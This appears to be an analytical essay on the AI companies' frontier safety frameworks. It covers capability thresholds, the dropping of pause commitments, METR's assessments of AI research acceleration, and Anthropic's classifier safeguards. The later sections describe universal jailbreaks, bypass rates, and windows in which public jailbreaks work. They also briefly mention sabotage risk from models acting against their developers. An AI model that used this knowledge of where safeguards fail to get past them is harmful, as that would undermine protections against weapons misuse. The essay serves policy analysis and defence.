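| Breaking into a network | AI carries out the whole attack on a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection | AI substantially contributes to an attack on a network with security typical of its kind, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
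| Finding unknown software flaws | AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that uses all the best-practice protections | AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Small groups making weapons | People with low or moderate skill gain the scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | People with low or moderate skill gain the scientific ability to succeed at complex chemical or biological work |

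Most of these changes make a scenario easier to meet. For example, an attack on an ordinary company's network now counts, and the AI no longer has to do everything itself. But in cybersecurity, Meta also added a requirement for casualties or financial loss, and "significant" financial loss could mean almost any amount.

Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" is smaller than it looks. In 2025 a model already reached Meta's high level if it gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario, which is hard to distinguish from contributing substantially. The new wording matters more at the critical level, but only for dangers that arise during development. For deployment, Meta kept "uniquely enable" and the condition that it could not mitigate the risk. Meta now includes new catastrophic risks that it cannot "adequately characterize or bound", so a lack of knowledge about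 a risk can be a reason for caution.

### Weapons and AI research

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The revision lowered the required harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to about the same, but required the model to contribute more. In February, the model only had to give an expert-backed team significant help. Since May, it has had to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish.

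If a model greatly helped such a team with a weapon far worse than COVID-19 but could not replace the specialist, it might have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the May one. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross the May threshold but not the February one. Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat better, which is plausible if the shortage of specialists is what currently prevents such attacks. Whether more models would cross the new threshold than the old one is not clear from the wording alone.

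OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is well above Anthropic's threshold, though the two companies measure different things and their figures are not strictly comparable. One way to reach OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up, and one way to reach Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress.

### Two models put through the wordings

Two hypothetical models show how much the wording matters. Model A helps people with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, and it helps them far more than anything available in 2021 or 2023. Several rival developers already sell models that are just as helpful. Model A cannot help experts design anything new.

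Model B finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which no other model can do. Its developer expects it to speed up AI progress by 60 percent but not to replace the research staff. The developer has not yet given it any important work or access to sensitive systems.

| Framework | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Not critical, because people could use rivals' models instead. High only if Meta finds significant uplift over those models | Critical if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment |
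| Meta, 2026 | High | At least high. Critical if it could contribute to an attack during development, or if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High in biology | Critical in cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Crosses the threshold for known weapons | Crosses no threshold |

Under Meta's 2025 wording, Model A might count as moderate risk and go on general release, because the public could already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic would both require safeguards for it. Model B would meet OpenAI's conditions for a halt, but its abilities would not trigger any particular mitigation under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would have to cover the model in a risk report if it judged the additional risk significant, and it could still choose to restrict the model.

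Model B resembles OpenAI's Astra, which crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity less than seventeen months after OpenAI published it in April 2025. When the threshold was published, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "sounds extremely high". A company that tries to set a threshold its models won't reach has to predict how fast they will improve, and in a field moving this quickly it can easily guess wrong.

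### What the evidence says

If the threat of a stop makes thresholds more extreme, companies that promise stricter responses should have higher thresholds, and companies that soften their responses should lower their thresholds.

Meta's 2026 revision fits the second prediction, since Meta both removed its "stop development" label and made most of its scenarios easier to meet. Its 2025 framework hints at a motive. Meta wrote that basing thresholds on outcomes would help it avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone", and that it wanted to prevent catastrophes without unduly hindering innovation. A company can have good reasons for both aims, but not wanting to hinder innovation would give it a reason to prefer a higher threshold when crossing means a stop.

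Another possible explanation for the new wording is that Meta moved its framework towards the language of the law. As Anterola and colleagues describe them, the Californian and New York laws cover risks of "materially contributing" to a catastrophe, which is much closer to "substantially contribute" than to "uniquely enable".

OpenAI and Anthropic have also softened their responses, and the prediction does worse with them.

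| Revision | Change in response | Change in thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed the release of high-risk models with sufficient safeguards | Dropped persuasion and removed one route to the critical level in biology |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Ended its pause commitment | Dropped its lower threshold for AI research and the cybersecurity category, required greater harm from new weapons, and added a threshold for sabotage |
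| Meta, April 2026 | Replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations" | Made most scenarios easier to meet and added loss of control |

Fortune (2025) reported that after the change, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. This loosened the policy less than it seems, because OpenAI's earlier scores already took safeguards into account. Despite this added flexibility, OpenAI did not lower its thresholds, and it dropped the 2023 rule that a model was critical if it could help anyone create a known biological threat.

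Anthropic's revision is the clearest case against the prediction. After giving up its pause commitment, the company could have lowered its thresholds without risking a stop, but it mostly raised or removed them. One that it removed was the lower threshold for AI research, set at fully automating entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before dropping this threshold, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult.

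Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case for safety. Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so it was not simply avoiding the work. But the episode shows that a company may want to remove a threshold its models are approaching even when crossing it would not immediately require a halt.

The new sabotage threshold fits the theory better. Anthropic sets it low, at the point where serious sabotage becomes plausible, and promises only to publish reports on the danger. The threshold for automated AI research, the only one that can trigger a promise to delay, is much higher. A self-interested company would set the thresholds this way, but so would a sensible designer, because stronger responses ought to require greater danger.

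Comparisons between companies do not settle the question either. The Frontier Model Forum compared the biology thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that they differed only slightly. All of them concern a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. Yet the companies' responses ranged from Meta's "stop development" to Google DeepMind's rule that allows training to continue under adequate security.

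Microsoft promises to pause if its mitigations fall behind the risk, and it assigns a model to its top level if the model significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known weapon. OpenAI rates a model that gives a novice similar help as High, a level at which development can continue. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the threat of a stop pushed thresholds toward extreme outcomes.

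This core threshold was also within reach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that the models had crossed the threshold.

The thresholds for AI research give the theory some support. OpenAI promises to halt at a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic makes a conditional promise to delay at a twofold one. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that other demanding requirements may have a similar effect to a threatened stop, as in the invented example. In an update to its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance and mitigation, though it had not promised to stop at those levels.

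Several studies compare many frameworks, but none tests whether frameworks with stricter responses set more extreme thresholds. METR's survey records whether companies have thresholds, not how hard they are to reach. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Researchers would struggle to rank thresholds this vague by how extreme they are.

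Even a good ranking would cover only about a dozen companies, and their frameworks are not independent. OpenAI borrowed criteria from Meta, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker conditions, others face pressure to match them. Competition could therefore raise thresholds throughout the industry, whatever each company has promised to do when it crosses them.

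The incentive in the example is real, but there is little evidence that it has shaped actual thresholds. Only Meta's revision fits well, and even that change may be explained by the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reduced the burden of crossing a threshold more directly, by changing what they promise to do afterwards.

### The case for extreme thresholds

A high threshold for stopping may be a good idea whatever the company's motives. A stop deprives people of a useful model and gives less careful developers time to catch up, so it makes sense to reserve it for dangers that milder measures cannot handle. If the company in the example promised to stop at its lowest threshold, there would be a 60 percent chance that it had to stop, often for a model that good safeguards could have made acceptable. After one or two such stops, its managers would probably rewrite the policy, whereas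 they might keep a promise that they expected to have only a 2 percent chance of applying.

A company can also be more certain whether a model has an extreme ability. People disagree about whether a chatbot gives a novice "meaningful" help with biology, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgment about such words. People would disagree less about whether a model had built a dangerous pathogen without human help.

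This defence applies to thresholds that are extreme because the danger is extreme. It does not justify the wording "uniquely enable", under which a very dangerous model can fall below the threshold because a competitor has one just as dangerous. In that case, one company's stop would achieve less, so the right response may be different, but the danger to the public is no smaller.

Waiting for an extreme ability also leaves little time to act. Once a model can carry out an unprecedented attack, a thief can already steal its weights, and the company may need safeguards that take years to develop. A high threshold for stopping is reasonable only if the company has already started preparing at a lower one.

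### Several thresholds with graded responses

A company can set more than one threshold, requiring modest precautions at a low one, stronger safeguards at a higher one, and a stop only at the top. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks already use such tiers to trigger mitigations well before the risk becomes intolerable.

In the invented example, suppose the company adds mitigations at the lowest threshold and stops only at the extreme one. It expects to pay $0.3 billion for the mitigations and $0.4 billion for the possible stop. If the early mitigations prevent the other losses, its expected total is $0.7 billion, compared with $3.4 billion under a single extreme threshold. The public also gets protection much sooner.

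But tiers don't remove the incentive to put the stop at the highest threshold. If the company moved the stop down to the middle threshold, its expected cost would rise from $0.7 billion to $4.3 billion. Someone who thinks the middle threshold is too dangerous to cross would get earlier mitigations from this arrangement, but not the stop they want.

The lower tiers are most useful when they prompt the company to start work it will need later. OpenAI explains its High threshold for AI self-improvement this way. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels serve a similar purpose.

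Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding versions of the same mitigations, but version 3.4 of its policy has none. Its models could come close to doubling the rate of AI progress before the policy's main requirements for automated research applied.

A company can also weaken a system of tiers by leaving the top one undefined, as Anthropic did with its higher safety levels. It can then promise a severe response at that tier without constraining itself. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies state the probability and severity of harm they would accept, partly because outsiders could then see when a company had weakened its standards. It also recommends safety margins, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

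Another remedy is to have someone other than the company set minimum standards for thresholds. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds and a shared method of measuring them. Companies could make these thresholds stricter but not weaker. If somebody enforced the minimum, a company could no longer save money by choosing a more extreme threshold than its rivals.

They made the most progress on AI research, where their method is to measure the rate of AI progress, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They could produce numbers for cybersecurity, but only by relying on uncertain assumptions. They found too little evidence to set a number for biology, where the companies' thresholds agree most closely.

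## Whether a company can tell, and will admit, that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold has no effect until the company finds that a model has crossed it and says so. The tests may be too weak to show whether it has, and the people who interpret them may prefer one answer. Both problems are worse when a crossing would force the company to stop development, because weak evidence rarely justifies such a drastic step and the people judging the evidence have more to lose.

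### The zone of ambiguity

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says that this mostly did not happen. Its models clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not establish whether they had crossed them, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models now have enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily. If a model failed those tests, Anthropic could argue that the risk was low. It can't argue that about a model that passes, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because the model may still be little use to someone who has to grow cells and handle samples. Anthropic was already in this position in May 2025, when it turned on its stricter safeguards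 as a precaution.

Two studies from February 2026 show that help from language models can have different effects on biology tasks done at a computer and on work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems solvable at a computer. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and novices who had it often came close to or exceeded the performance of human experts. The only exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which the two groups scored about the same.

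*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 people to work with language models or with only the internet. Both groups had little experience, averaging between 4 and 5 on a 30-point scale. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material, and the main measure was how many completed the core set.

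Only four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other, but this too fell just short of significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

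That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, so the trial cannot establish that the models were harmless. So few people finished that, even if the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The participants were also novices. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers people who already have some technical training, and the result may not hold for them.

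The trial was also out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published it, because it had tested models from mid-2025 and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6.

A reasonable person could cite the completion rates as evidence that the danger is small, or the computer tasks and the pooled estimate as evidence that it is growing. What a company should do in the meantime depends on how well each response works and what its drawbacks are.

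### How much evidence each response needs

Suppose a model will cause 100 units of harm if it is dangerous. Mitigations cost 4 units and prevent 80 percent of the harm, while stopping costs 40 units and prevents all of it. These figures are invented, and they assume the company counts harm to the public as well as to itself.

If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, mitigations prevent 80*p* units of expected harm, which outweighs their downside of 4 units when *p* is above 5 percent. A stop prevents 100*p* units but has a downside of 40, so it beats doing nothing only when *p* is above 40 percent.

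The table gives the expected total cost of each choice, counting both the response and the remaining harm. It includes a weaker set of mitigations that also costs 4 units but prevents only 10 percent of the harm.

| Response | If *p* is 2% | If *p* is 20% | If *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **2** | 20 | 60 |
| Mitigations that prevent 80% | 4.4 | **8** | **16** |
| Mitigations that prevent 10% | 5.8 | 22 | 58 |
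| Stop | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A company in the zone of ambiguity might put *p*, the probability that its model has crossed a threshold, at 20 percent. It should then add the good mitigations without first settling the question, but it could not justify a stop on the same evidence. This is why Anthropic turned on safeguards in 2025 when it could not rule out a crossing, though in its view the same uncertainty would have been a poor reason to halt development.

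The argument holds only if the mitigations are effective. In this example, the weak mitigations are justified only when the probability is above 40 percent, the same as for stopping. They are never the best choice, because doing nothing has a lower expected loss below 40 percent and stopping has a lower expected loss above it. A company that adds weak safeguards on ambiguous evidence may look cautious without making anyone much safer.

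The best choice also depends on the size of the harm. With 100 units at stake and good mitigations available, stopping is never best, even if the danger is certain, because the total loss is 24 units with mitigations and 40 with a stop. With 1,000 units at stake, mitigations are worth using once the probability of danger exceeds 0.5 percent, and stopping is better than mitigating above 18 percent. People who expect a much worse catastrophe can therefore reasonably want a halt after seeing the same inconclusive tests.

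Not every stop costs 40. A pause of a few days costs much less than abandoning a model, and a company could justify it with about as little evidence as it would need to justify mitigations. But a few days won't resolve a question that takes months to study in a laboratory trial.

### Pressure on the people who decide

The example assumes that a company reports its honest estimate of *p*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains why this was difficult at Anthropic. He writes that staff knew that if they declared a model past one of the higher thresholds, for advanced weapons or for AI research, the policy would require Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. That could severely damage the company and, in his opinion, do the public little good.

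Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He felt the same pressure about safeguards, which the company wanted to say were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it were not in that position.

His testimony about the pressure is credible because it embarrasses his employer, though it also supports the change he was defending. His assurance about the decisions is weaker evidence, because people who reason under pressure usually find their own conclusions reasonable. They may even be right when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, since a careful person could then defend either answer. A company could make ten defensible decisions in a row, all of them convenient for it, and nobody could show which one was wrong.

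Companies would also face pressure over safeguards under the alternative policies. If a company may continue only with adequate mitigations, it can freely admit that a model is dangerous but may be tempted to overrate the mitigations. Dropping the promise to stop would reduce the pressure on the people who measure capability, but it might increase the pressure on those who measure safeguards.

Karnofsky expected honesty in risk reports to be easier because Anthropic had not attached drastic consequences to particular conclusions. Anthropic's threshold for AI research offers a partial test of this, because the company assessed its models in this area both before and after it gave up its commitment to pause.

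### The AI research threshold before and after the pause

In March 2025 Anthropic split its existing threshold for AI research into two. The lower one was the entry-level threshold that the company later dropped. A model would cross the higher threshold if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

When Anthropic found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, it admitted that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given a similar warning about the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to deal with the ambiguity, because Anthropic could write the reports without first deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

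Version 3.0 came two weeks later and kept only the higher threshold. Its new wording, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified the overall rate and said that this did not significantly change the policy.

The two readings are a long way apart, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double:

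1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work between four (2²) and nine (3²) times as fast.
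3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To sustain the new pace, the figure may now have to be about ten.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. Even so, a company whose AI tools had merely doubled its researchers' productivity would have met the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 and fallen far short of it on the other. Anthropic settled on the second reading, which makes the threshold much harder to meet.

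In its first risk report, released with version 3.0, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a negative. It had also overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

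Outsiders without METR's access could not have checked much of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The miscounted answer favoured the conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic published the report on the day it ended its pause commitment, so fear of a pause cannot easily explain why the error was still in the published version. However, staff presumably prepared much of the report while the old policy still applied.

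### What METR found in the autumn

Anthropic redefined the threshold again in July. Its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covered models up to 15 July. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

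The public statement that the factor was less than two was accurate, since the figure was 1.97. But it was misleading, because the threshold is two and a reader could as easily have imagined 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

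On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's research up to October. Most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was.

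METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI by October, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but a twelvefold gain would have far exceeded Anthropic's threshold if the company had defined it by researchers' productivity.

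Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The published figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Version 3.4 sets the threshold at twice the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before. The actual rate is only about 1.6 times that. Starting from an estimate of 2.5, which is well within METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.9, just under the threshold.

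So even a well-informed outsider with months of access could not say for certain whether Anthropic had met its own definition. The public has less evidence to judge by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

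### Anthropic's admission

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Zinner compared the wording of the company's position on the threshold across successive versions of its prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | In the past it had failed to notice one until afterwards, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
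| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the threshold can also depend on how fast the company's models are improving and are likely to improve.

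Companies have good reason to count expectations when judging whether a threshold has been crossed, because waiting for proof would delay their precautions by a model generation. Anthropic says in its prospectus that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it, and by then the new models may already be helping to build their successors.

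A forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so someone who followed its safety policy but not its share offering could easily have missed the news.

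### Whether dropping the pause made the admission easier

In February, Anthropic said it had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but in November, after dropping its pause commitment, it said it had. One would expect this if Karnofsky's argument is right, but also for at least four other reasons.

Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that about six weeks before METR's study, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. A later card for a smaller model gave about 1.7, and METR's estimate was 1.9 once it included the newest internal models. The models had improved, which may be enough to explain the change. But the private August report already contained an indicator that implied 1.97, so the public figures were also catching up with what the company knew.

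The definition had also changed. In February, the threshold was met if one model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. By November, it was met if overall progress had doubled or soon would. Anthropic might have answered no in November under the old definition, or yes earlier in the year under the new one. Anthropic has removed the lower threshold, so it no longer has to say whether its models can replace entry-level researchers.

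METR, an outside reviewer, finished gathering evidence on 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact those findings before publication, so when it wrote on 2 November that it might imminently meet the threshold, it probably knew that METR would put the speed-up at about a factor of two. A denial would have looked foolish when the findings appeared three days later.

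Finally, the admission appeared in a securities filing. American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to mention a threshold that the company might be crossing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offers about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise around $60 billion.

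The admission may also have helped sell the shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as a business plan centered on AI that improves AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept that plan would welcome faster research. The commercial incentive to admit crossing a biological weapons threshold would be very different.

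One comparison avoids most of these confounds. In August, almost six months after removing its pause commitment, Anthropic described the same evidence to the public and to METR, and the public version was more reassuring. Removing the commitment was therefore not enough to make the company fully candid. Other pressures remained, such as the wish to keep information from competitors and to avoid alarming people.

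The August report did contain some unwelcome news. As Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that it had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded one of its February verdicts. This fits Karnofsky's prediction about risk reports better, though the news concerned a failure of safeguards, not a dangerous new capability.

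A company may admit that it has crossed a threshold even if it has promised to stop when that happens. OpenAI designated Astra a Critical model under a framework that could require a halt, but it already had safeguards that it considered sufficient. Anthropic likewise had stricter safeguards ready when it made its precautionary decision in May 2025. Both cases suggest that companies find it easier to acknowledge a crossing once they have an acceptable response, even under a policy that could require a halt.

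Anthropic had no such response for its higher thresholds, because Karnofsky saw no way to meet their security requirements in time without pausing. Anthropic probably would not have declared the AI research threshold met in November, based on a forecast, if doing so had obliged it to stop. It could have waited for firmer evidence, and the uncertainty in METR's figures would have made waiting seem reasonable.

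Karnofsky is therefore probably right that the pause made honesty harder, although the events of 2026 do not prove it. But the admission was easier partly because less depended on it, since under version 3.4 meeting the threshold leads to a delay only if the conditions about competitors also hold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still evaluating the implications.

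## Whether mitigations work well enough to make a stop unnecessary

A company that continues development after its model crosses a threshold can rely on its mitigations more for some dangers than for others. Anthropic has made it much harder to get help with biological weapons from its models. But RAND has judged that no company can yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and filters stop working once a developer publishes the weights. For models that might act against their developers, the main evidence that they won't cause a catastrophe is that they aren't yet capable enough.

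### The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on new protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the measures against misuse. Anthropic designed them to stop an attacker who lacks expert training and would need the model's help dozens of times over weeks or months. A single leaked answer would not get such an attacker far, so they would need a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its protections on most questions in a subject and still produces detailed, accurate answers.

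Anthropic put several obstacles in the way:

- The model learns in training to refuse dangerous requests.
- Classifiers, which are separate language models, read questions and answers as they appear and block those that would help someone make a weapon.
- Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed.
- Outsiders can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and contractors look for others on public forums and black markets.
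- When a jailbreak turns up, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations of it and train the classifiers to block them.

Customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block can ask for an exemption, which Anthropic grants only after vetting them.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifiers by inviting the public to attack them. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded with the first question, only four succeeded with all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. The answers participants obtained also tended to be incomplete, scoring about 70 percent as high over the eight questions as answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic concedes that much of this gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

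Before the launch, Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers it planned to use.

| What Anthropic tried to get past the classifiers | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Material from its own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions altered with known jailbreaks, in about 10,000 versions | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had drawn detailed answers in an earlier bounty programme | 98.3% |
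| VCT, a public test of virology knowledge | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The last two figures are less worrying than they look because both tests leave out the most dangerous questions, and Anthropic did not expect to block everything the tests include.

Anthropic can also repair the classifiers quickly. In one experiment with about 16,000 prompts from past attacks, it trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying one can take days.

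These are good results, but they don't directly measure how robust the system was in use. The classifiers the public attacked were larger than the ones Anthropic deployed, and Anthropic set the deployed ones to raise fewer false alarms, which could make them easier to get past. The public challenge concerned chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. The automated tests used attacks Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic expects people to find new jailbreaks, and it does not aim to stop those that work on only a few questions.

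Once one person publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can copy it, so four out of 339 isn't an attacker's chance of success either. That chance depends on how often someone publishes a jailbreak and how long each one lasts. If a new one appeared every 30 days and Anthropic took three days to fix it, attackers would have a working jailbreak 10 percent of the time. If each fix took ten days, they would have one a third of the time. Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

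Under that forecast, an attacker who needs regular advice over several months would be locked out on most days, but one who needs only a few days of access could still get everything they needed. Anthropic thinks the second kind of attacker is less likely, but says it can't be confident of this and acknowledges that its protection against them is weaker. So the value of the filters depends partly on a judgment about how people make weapons, and testing the filters can't confirm that judgment.

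Classifiers also work only when they are switched on. Anthropic had left its classifiers off for millions of exchanges with contractors, and nobody would have discovered this by attacking them.

Anthropic concluded that the safeguards met its ASL-3 standard, which required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It interpreted this as placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It rejected stricter readings, such as blocking every path or being completely effective on the most likely ones, because the burdens would be out of proportion to the benefits. It also said that nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence. This is a reasonable way to run a product, but like OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize", it doesn't establish how much risk remains.

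### What the safeguards cost and why Anthropic built them

The safeguards were a small burden compared with a halt. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the extra computing as "moderate" but gives no figure. The classifiers also block some harmless work. In the repair experiment, they wrongly blocked 21.5 percent of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9 percent. This would seriously inconvenience a biologist, though most users would never notice. Anthropic expected to reduce these errors by training on more examples of harmless biology.

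Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with this level of protection. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the pressure the policy created. He is less sure that the result deserved all the effort, and he does not rank chemical and biological weapons made by novices among the very worst dangers from AI. Anthropic likewise says in its announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards and that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible.

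If Karnofsky is right, the safeguards are evidence for both sides. They show that a company can protect a dangerous model well enough to release it, at least against novices. But anyone who cites them as a reason to do without halt commitments has to explain why companies will build the next safeguards, which will be harder to build, without the threat of a pause.

### OpenAI's safeguards at its High level

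OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, expanded its testing, consulted outside experts and added security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025. For cybersecurity, it uses classifiers and cross-conversation checks that it introduced or improved during 2026.

Harmful requests are harder to filter in cybersecurity than in biology. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a security engineer and a criminal may both ask whether a piece of software has a flaw. A filter strict enough to stop attackers would also block many defenders. OpenAI therefore relies more on knowing who the user is, and runs an access programme for defenders.

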